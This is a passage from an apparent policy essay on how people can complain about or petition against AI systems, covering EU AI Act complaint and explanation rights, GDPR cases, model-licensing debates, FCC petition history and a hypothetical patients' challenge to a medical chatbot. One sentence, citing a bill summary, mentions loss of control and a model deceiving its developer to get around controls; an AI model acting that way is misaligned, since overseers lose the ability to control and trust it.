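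People who work with a developer can report it anonymously through a third channel for whistleblowers, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. Other complainants must give their names. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with dangers from advanced AI, used its November *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* to ask for stronger protection for outsiders who give the Commission information.

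### Authorities without a front door

The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* called complaints from individuals "an essential contribution" to enforcement. EU countries had until August 2, 2025, to name their market surveillance authorities, but *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that only eight of the 27 were on the Commission's list of national contact points by March 2026. The Commission's page marked three of those eight as provisional.

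Some countries have probably caught up since then, but Denmark was still behind when the transparency rules took effect in August 2026. Its bill had lapsed because of an election, and the ministry was still working out who would supervise the rules. Johan Busse, who chairs the country's Data Ethics Council, said in B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) that a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain.

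The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). No decision on an Article 85 complaint appears to have become public by early December. Authorities may have rejected some complaints privately, since they do not have to publish a refusal to investigate.

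### The right to an explanation

Article 86 could help people flagged by a system like SyRI. A person can demand a clear explanation when a public body or company bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system and the decision seriously affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers decisions about benefits, jobs, education and credit, among others, but not decisions based on systems that run critical infrastructure.

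The postponement makes it unclear how much of this right people can use now. The provisions that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027. The duty to tell people that such a system is involved in decisions about them is also postponed until then, and few people will ask for an explanation if they do not know the system was used.

Data protection law already offers a partial substitute. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the credit agency had to explain, in terms the customer could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied. If the agency considers some of this a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a judge, who decides what the customer may see. This handles the secrecy problem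 in SyRI better than either publishing a whole model or disclosing nothing.

That right, however, applies to decisions that are effectively fully automated. Article 86 should matter most where an official makes the final decision but relies on a score.

### What equality bodies can find out

Article 77 of the AI Act gives powers to public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. Private individuals and campaign groups cannot use these powers themselves. An affected person can take a case to one of these bodies, but has no guarantee that it will use its powers.

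A Dutch complaint shows why access to technical evidence matters. Robin Pocornie, a student in Amsterdam, complained in 2022 that exam-monitoring software had trouble detecting her face because she is Black. That December, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found enough evidence to presume discrimination and told her university to disprove it. After the university produced further data, the Institute accepted in October 2023 that the software had not put her at a disadvantage. The Institute depended heavily on the evidence the two sides chose to provide.

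Under Article 77, such a body can obtain the documentation that the AI Act requires companies to keep, and if that is not enough, it can ask for a technical test of a high-risk system. Since the July amendments, the body makes its request to the market surveillance authority, which must get the documents from the company if necessary. This could save a small equality body from arguing with a large company, but it will not work well in a country that has no functioning market surveillance authority. The body can still ask the company directly where another law gives it that power. Much of the documentation won't exist until the high-risk duties apply.

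### Representative actions by consumer bodies

A 2020 EU directive lets approved consumer organisations sue businesses on behalf of many people. They can seek redress, such as compensation, or an injunction, which does not require proof that anybody lost money. Article 110 of the AI Act added the Act to the list of laws they can enforce in this way.

A consumer body could now try to stop a company from selling an app that produces sexual images of real people without their consent. Unlike an Article 85 complainant, it would be a party to the case and would receive a ruling it could appeal. It might have to argue that the people in the images count as consumers, since many would never have used the app.

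The directive would not have helped against SyRI, because it covers how businesses treat consumers, and SyRI was a government system for detecting benefit fraud. People affected by such systems still depend on national rules such as the Dutch one. The directive also generally makes the losing side pay the winner's costs, so a consumer body needs money before it can sue a large technology company.

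### How data protection complaints compare

The GDPR gives complainants two rights that Article 85 of the AI Act does not. They can take the authority to court if they disagree with its decision or if it doesn't update them within three months. They can also ask a non-profit organisation to act for them, and countries may let such organisations complain without being asked.

In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a GDPR complaint is not like a petition, and that judges must be able to review the substance of the data protection authority's decision. In 2024 it held that an authority that finds a violation does not always have to impose a fine or other measure. The complainant can therefore demand a properly reasoned decision but not a particular penalty.

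Clearview AI, which settled with the American Civil Liberties Union over its face database, lost a complaint of this kind in Greece. In May 2021 the digital rights group Homo Digitalis complained on behalf of a woman who had asked the company for her data. On July 13, 2022, the Greek data protection authority fined Clearview €20 million, ordered it to answer her, banned it from collecting the faces of people in Greece and told it to delete those it had already collected. One woman's complaint led to an order covering the whole country. But Clearview has no office in the EU and denied that EU law applied to it. European authorities have had great difficulty enforcing their decisions against it.

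Many complaints take much longer. noyb, a Vienna-based privacy organisation, listed 890 cases in autumn 2026, of which 408 (46 per cent) were still pending. Norway's authority fined Microsoft's advertising company Xandr €8.5 million in October 2026 over a complaint from 2020. Berlin's authority took three years to rule that German parties had targeted voters illegally. noyb tends to choose difficult cases against large companies, so the average complaint may take less time.

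noyb is now using the same procedure against the AI industry. In October it filed five complaints against Scale AI over the alleged surveillance of people who do paid work on its AI-training platform, described in noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. Workers who fear losing their income can benefit from having an organisation complain for them. The GDPR protects only personal data, though, so it offers no help to someone whose objection to an AI system is that it gives dangerous advice.

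### Should an authority have to answer?

More than 100 civil society organisations asked for stronger rights to complain and seek redress when the EU was drafting the AI Act. The European Parliament adopted much of this in its 2023 version, which would have required an authority to tell complainants the outcome and let them go to court if it ignored them for three months. The final Act left out these provisions, so its weak complaint right was a deliberate choice.

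The official justification, in the European Commission's *Recital 170*, is that European and national laws "already provide effective remedies" to people whom AI harms. This is partly true, since the SyRI coalition and the Greek complainant both won without an AI Act. But neither the Convention nor the GDPR lets people enforce the AI Act's new duties, such as labeling a deepfake or testing a high-risk system.

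A better argument for letting regulators set their own priorities is that complaints come from people who know something is wrong and have the time to write about it. SyRI did not notify the people it flagged, so an authority that spent all its time answering complaints might never have looked at it. The AI Office, with a few dozen specialists, could also lose months to trivial reports, as the FCC's lawyers did to their backlog of petitions.

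EU competition law has dealt with this problem since the *Automec* judgment of 1992, which allows the European Commission to reject a complaint about a cartel or monopoly because other cases matter more. The Commission must still consider the complaint carefully and give reasons, which the complainant can challenge in court. The judges check whether the reasons are sound but leave the priorities to the Commission.

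The AI Act could adopt the same rule without requiring an investigation of every complaint. The AI Office must already give national authorities a reasoned answer within four months. It could do the same for individuals and organisations, and publish a single reply to complaints that raise the same point. This would take some staff time, but a regulator should be able to explain in a page why it decided not to investigate.

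## What a petition against an AI model release would require

WLBT's viewers could oppose the station's licence renewal, but an AI company usually doesn't have to apply for permission to release a new model. Lawmakers would have to give some authority the power to block a release before the public could petition it to do so.

### Does any government have to approve a model first?

No US or EU law in force in December 2026 requires a developer to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model, so the public has no application to oppose. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to notify the European Commission, test the models and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

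California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that regulate the most powerful AI models through transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The voluntary federal review under President Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify.

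The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order really created an involuntary licensing system, and the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 are good evidence for that. But a White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). As long as the government denies making these decisions, an outsider has no official decision to challenge.

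China comes closest to requiring approval. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its service with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. In practice, officials test the service, largely for forbidden political content, and can delay its launch. The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude models a company only develops or uses internally. Users may complain to the authorities, but complaining does not make them parties to the approval.

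Congress is considering proposals that are closer to a permit requirement. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, the only one with a Republican sponsor, would put government evaluators inside companies, though most of its provisions would take 18 months to start. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. A Senate draft from September would also let the government block unsafe models, but unlike the other three it would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

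A law requiring approval for a model's release would not automatically let the public take part in the decision. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an "interested person" may appear before an agency only so far as the orderly conduct of business permits, which gives the agency broad discretion to refuse. The Center for American Progress wants courts to be able to review government decisions that restrict a model. This would protect a developer whose model had been blocked, but someone who thought the government should have blocked a model would need a separate right.

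### The case for licensing, and Tom Wheeler's objection

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress to create an agency that would license the most capable AI systems and could revoke those licences. The same year, a bipartisan framework from Senator Blumenthal's office proposed that developers of sophisticated general-purpose models register with an independent body. To hold a licence, they would have to test their models before deployment, manage risks and report incidents.

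The best argument for licensing is that some mistakes are irreversible. A court can punish a company for releasing a model that helps somebody make a pathogen, but it cannot retrieve the copies people have downloaded. Licensing also requires an authority to make and record a decision, which gives the public something to contest.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, opposes licensing AI in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). The FCC oversees more than three million radio spectrum licences. Wheeler writes that the government expected broadcast licences to promote diverse voices, competition and fairness, but weakened or dropped these expectations at the industry's request. The licences came to protect the businesses that held them, and those businesses turned their economic power into political power.

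The history of broadcasting mostly supports Wheeler, since stations gained longer licence terms and protection from rivals. But part of the argument depends on scarcity, because two stations cannot use the same channel in the same place, so each licence excludes other applicants. A safety permit for AI need not limit how many companies can hold one.

Permits could still favour large companies, which can best afford the tests. The secrecy of the current federal review adds to their advantage. Stan reported in September that a coalition from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework.

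Wheeler also doubts that a licensing agency could reach everyone. The FCC once shut down a pirate radio station in a Brooklyn attic that consisted of a laptop and an ordinary transmitter. Similarly, anyone who can download a model can run it without permission. The White House planned to exempt lower-cost open models from its review anyway, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

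Wheeler would instead have a new agency enforce standards for what AI products do. The FCC, for example, made sure that Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy, did not cause radio interference, without telling the manufacturer how to design it. If the new agency could order a product off the market for failing a standard, people could petition it to do so and appeal if it refused. A petition therefore requires an authority that can stop a product, but that authority does not have to issue licences.

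### When could people file?

Outsiders know least about a model before its release, which is also the obvious time to petition against it. Viewers could judge WLBT by what it had broadcast, but a new model may have had no users outside the company. A petition before release makes most sense where harm would be irreversible, especially if the company plans to let people download the model.

Companies update AI systems so often that tying petitions to a fixed renewal date would work less well than it did for television stations. In *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) proposes that cities periodically "re-commission" the AI systems they use, under contracts with clauses on updates and end dates. A law on commercial models could similarly allow petitions once a year and after any major change.

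A serious incident could also trigger the right to petition, depending on how the term is defined. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, as summarised by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), covers theft of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Another federal draft, unlike state laws, does not require actual harm, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. None of these definitions seems to fit a chatbot that gives slightly dangerous advice to thousands of people, so a petition right should also cover a documented pattern of smaller failures.

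### What would they have to show?

A petitioner cannot win without some standard for judging the release, but "the public interest" would be a poor one on its own. Almost any model has critics, so officials could choose the complaints that suited them, as they did at the FCC in 2025. Cohen and Suzor point out that wider standing will achieve little unless the law sets limits on AI that a court can enforce.

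A narrower test might require the petitioner to present specific evidence that a model breaks a published safety standard, fails much more often than its developer claimed, or causes a serious harm that the developer could reasonably prevent. The burden of proof should then move to the developer, which has the test results and the logs. In the WLBT hearing, the FCC put the burden on the viewers and nearly made their standing worthless.

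Petitioners would also need some of that evidence early, including the company's tests on the disputed behaviour, reports of similar incidents and a saved copy of the model version they are complaining about. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve forensic records after an incident, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. This would help petitioners only if they or their expert could see the relevant records.

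### Who speaks for a billion users?

No group can represent everyone who uses a popular model, let alone everyone else it affects. The legal scholar Richard Stewart examined a smaller version of this problem in *The Reformation of American Administrative Law* (1975). Courts had once mainly checked that agencies stayed within the powers Congress had given them. As Congress defined those powers more vaguely, judges began to insist that agencies hear all the interests a decision affected, an approach Stewart called interest representation.

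Stewart doubted that hearing from more groups could solve the problem of agency discretion. This takes time, and the groups that appear tend to be well funded and well organised. Even if every interest had a good lawyer, an agency would still have no rule for deciding how much weight to give each one. His criticism applies with more force to a general-purpose AI model, which affects programmers, schoolchildren and hospital patients in different ways.

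A petition process would work better if groups could speak about a particular harm without claiming to represent the whole public. An association of kidney patients can say a lot about what a chatbot tells people with kidney disease, but it has no special authority on how the chatbot writes essays. The regulator could check that the association has members who face the problem, and let other patient groups disagree.

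In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite went further by proposing to make a public-interest group a third party in regulation. The group would see all the information the regulator sees, take part in negotiations with the company, and have the same power as the regulator to sue or prosecute. A company that had won over the regulator would also have to win over the group. Other groups could compete for the role, so a group that grew lazy or too friendly with the company could lose it.

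The regulator would then be present when groups made deals like the broadcasters' citizen agreements, and rival groups could criticise the terms. But full access would be risky for some AI models, because a leak might reveal how to build a weapon or break into a network. For those subjects, the group might have to rely on an expert with security clearance.

### Deadlines, remedies and money

A deadline for ruling on petitions needs a consequence if the agency misses it. The Fox 29 petitioners could not appeal because the FCC would not rule, so a law could treat an agency's silence as a refusal that petitioners can appeal. US energy law already does this when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission does not act within 30 days on a request to reconsider a decision. The commission used to get around the limit by giving itself more time, until the D.C. Circuit ruled in 2020 that this could not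 keep challengers out of court.

The law should also offer remedies short of refusal, which the FCC hesitated to use because it was so severe. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend starting with persuasion and moving up through warnings and fines to suspension, with revocation as the last resort. A regulator might order an AI company to run a new test, turn off one feature, restrict one kind of use or return to an earlier version of the model.

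California's intervenor compensation pays groups only after a case ends, but a patients' association might need to hire doctors and testers before it could begin. Developers could pay into a fund that advances a fixed amount once the regulator accepts a petition. To discourage abuse, petitioners should swear to their evidence, name their funders and, as in broadcasting, accept no more than their expenses in a settlement. The regulator could fine a group for knowingly false evidence. A group that petitions in good faith and loses should not have to pay the developer's legal costs, or only wealthy groups would file.

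### A patients' group challenges a medical chatbot

Suppose an association of kidney patients learns that a medical chatbot sometimes recommends ibuprofen, which can damage their kidneys further. Volunteers hold 200 test conversations, in which they mention kidney disease early and ask about back pain later. The chatbot recommends ibuprofen in 24 of them, or 12 per cent. Given the size of the sample, the true rate is probably between 8 and 17 per cent. If 10,000 kidney patients a week ask a similar question, then at a rate of 12 per cent the chatbot gives unsafe advice to about 1,200 of them.

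Now suppose the company needs a licence every three years, under the FCC's procedures of the 1970s. A group that discovers the fault at a random point in the term waits about 18 months, on average, before it can file. It then waits another 18 months for a decision, if its case takes as long as the average petition did. Its chance of a hearing is at most 5.6 per cent, though a medical danger might get more attention than complaints about programmes did.

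The company can easily reply that the 24 conversations took place but were unusual, and the association cannot check this because it has no right to the logs before a hearing. The company can also update the chatbot and say the complaint is out of date. A regulator that followed the WMAL-TV decision could then find no important fact in dispute and renew the licence.

Under a faster procedure, the association files as soon as it has its 200 conversations. The company hands over its tests on kidney disease and any related incident reports within 10 days. The regulator decides on interim conditions by day 14, such as requiring the chatbot to ask about kidney disease before it names any painkiller and to refer anyone who has it to a pharmacist.

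An independent tester then runs 1,000 conversations on the disputed version and 1,000 on the current one. If doctors spend five minutes checking each conversation and charge $150 an hour, their review costs $25,000. By day 60, the regulator must lift the condition, keep it or order a hearing, and explain why.

| | 1970s broadcast rules | Faster procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait before filing | About 18 months | None |
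| Company's test results | No right to them before a hearing | Within 10 days |
| Interim conditions | None | By day 14 |
| Decision after filing | About 18 months | 60 days |
| Patients given unsafe advice after filing | About 94,000 | About 2,400 |

The last row assumes that the company changes nothing voluntarily and that the interim condition works perfectly. A responsible company might fix the fault within days of hearing about it, which would make the difference small. If the association's test was misleading, the condition would inconvenience people with an unnecessary question for about six weeks.

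Companies replace their models much faster than the FCC decided petitions. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and previewed GPT-5.6 on June 26, 2026, an average of one new version number every 54 days. By November, OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2. At that 54-day pace, about ten versions would come out during an 18-month case and about one during a 60-day case.

So even the faster procedure would often produce a ruling on a model the company had already replaced. The regulator's order would have to apply to the chatbot, whichever model it used, until the company showed that the fault was gone.

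The United States already has a similar but slower procedure. If the chatbot counted as a medical device, the association could send a citizen petition to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency must respond within 180 days, but its response can simply say that it has not yet reached a decision. Many general-purpose chatbots give medical advice without being sold as medical devices, so this option may not be available.

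### Could companies hear the challenge themselves?

The association could also go straight to the company, which can change its chatbot faster than any regulator can order the change. Cohen and Suzor argue that companies should make such challenges easier. They set three conditions: people must be able to organise, several people or bodies must share power over the company's decisions, and outsiders must have information the company does not control.

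Some AI companies have divided power on paper. At Anthropic, a trust with a public-interest purpose controls several board seats. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman in late 2023, but had to take him back after investors objected and staff threatened to resign. Cohen and Suzor note that the board never gave clear and specific reasons, so its decision looked arbitrary to outsiders. Giving such reasons might not have saved the decision, but it would have let the public judge whether the board was protecting anyone.

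Advisory boards have been weaker still, because a company can ignore them, choose what to ask them or close them down. Google dissolved its AI ethics board after employees objected to some of the members, and Twitter dropped its Trust and Safety Council after it changed owners. Members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned because the company had not consulted them about plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools.

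Cohen and Suzor suggest protecting internal critics from dismissal, as EU law does for data protection officers, and stopping auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. They also want companies to publish audit reports with limited redactions, and they want a public database where users can report incidents. The database would be particularly useful to the kidney patients, since a patient who receives bad advice may think it was a fluke.

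In December 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). The accord behind these deadlines is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), so a patients' group cannot enforce it. Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor, although the auditors may well find problems that outsiders would miss.

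Pressure from several directions works better than pressure from one. Cohen and Suzor describe how Australians exposed the errors in "robodebt", an unlawful government scheme that automated claims for supposed welfare debts. The public used direct complaints, social media, press coverage and class actions, while an ombudsman and the Senate investigated. A company's complaints desk could be useful in such an effort if people could also take their complaints elsewhere.

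### Delay, free speech, secrecy and rivals

Opponents could reasonably fear that petitions would keep useful systems from people who need them. If a model had a billion users and one in a million filed a petition, the regulator would receive 1,000 petitions, nearly three times as many as the FCC received against license renewals in nine years. The regulator could group petitions about the same fault and answer them together. A petition also should not stop a release automatically. The regulator could order a pause if the petitioner showed that serious and irreversible harm was likely, and otherwise let people use the model while it considered the case.

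The free-speech problem is harder. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state film censorship law, holding that a censor must prove that a film is not protected speech and may delay it only briefly before a judge decides. Nobody yet knows how far this applies to AI. In May 2025, the judge in the Florida case about a chatbot and a boy's death said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech.

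A petition about a measurable danger, such as a harmful drug recommendation, would be easier to defend than one accusing a model of political bias. The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could secretly demand changes to a model's output as a condition of release. Published reasons and quick access to a court would make such demands harder to hide, though officials could still use a safety complaint as a pretext.

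Trade secrets are easier to handle, because the kidney patients need to know how often the model recommends ibuprofen and do not need its weights or code. An independent expert could examine anything more sensitive, and the company would have to remove patients' identities from the logs. Cohen and Suzor argue that regulators should not readily accept claims of secrecy, and that any limits on access should be public and open to challenge. The classified benchmark in the federal review is a bigger obstacle, since judges are reluctant to overrule the government on national security.

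Rivals would try to use the procedure to delay each other's releases. Drug companies have used FDA citizen petitions to delay generic versions of their drugs. In 2007 Congress barred the FDA from delaying a generic drug because of a petition unless public health required it, and made petitioners disclose who was paying them. Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti later found that the FDA denied more than nine in ten of the petitions covered by this law, most of which came from brand-name companies. The same rules would suit AI, where a competitor could easily finance a friendly patients' group.

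A sincere group can also harm other people if it persuades the regulator to restrict something they value. Someone who lives hours from a doctor may accept a higher risk of bad advice than the kidney association would. The regulator should hear from such users before it imposes a lasting condition, and should keep the condition as narrow as the evidence allows. For example, requiring the chatbot to ask about kidney disease before it recommends a painkiller protects the association's members and still lets everyone else use the chatbot.
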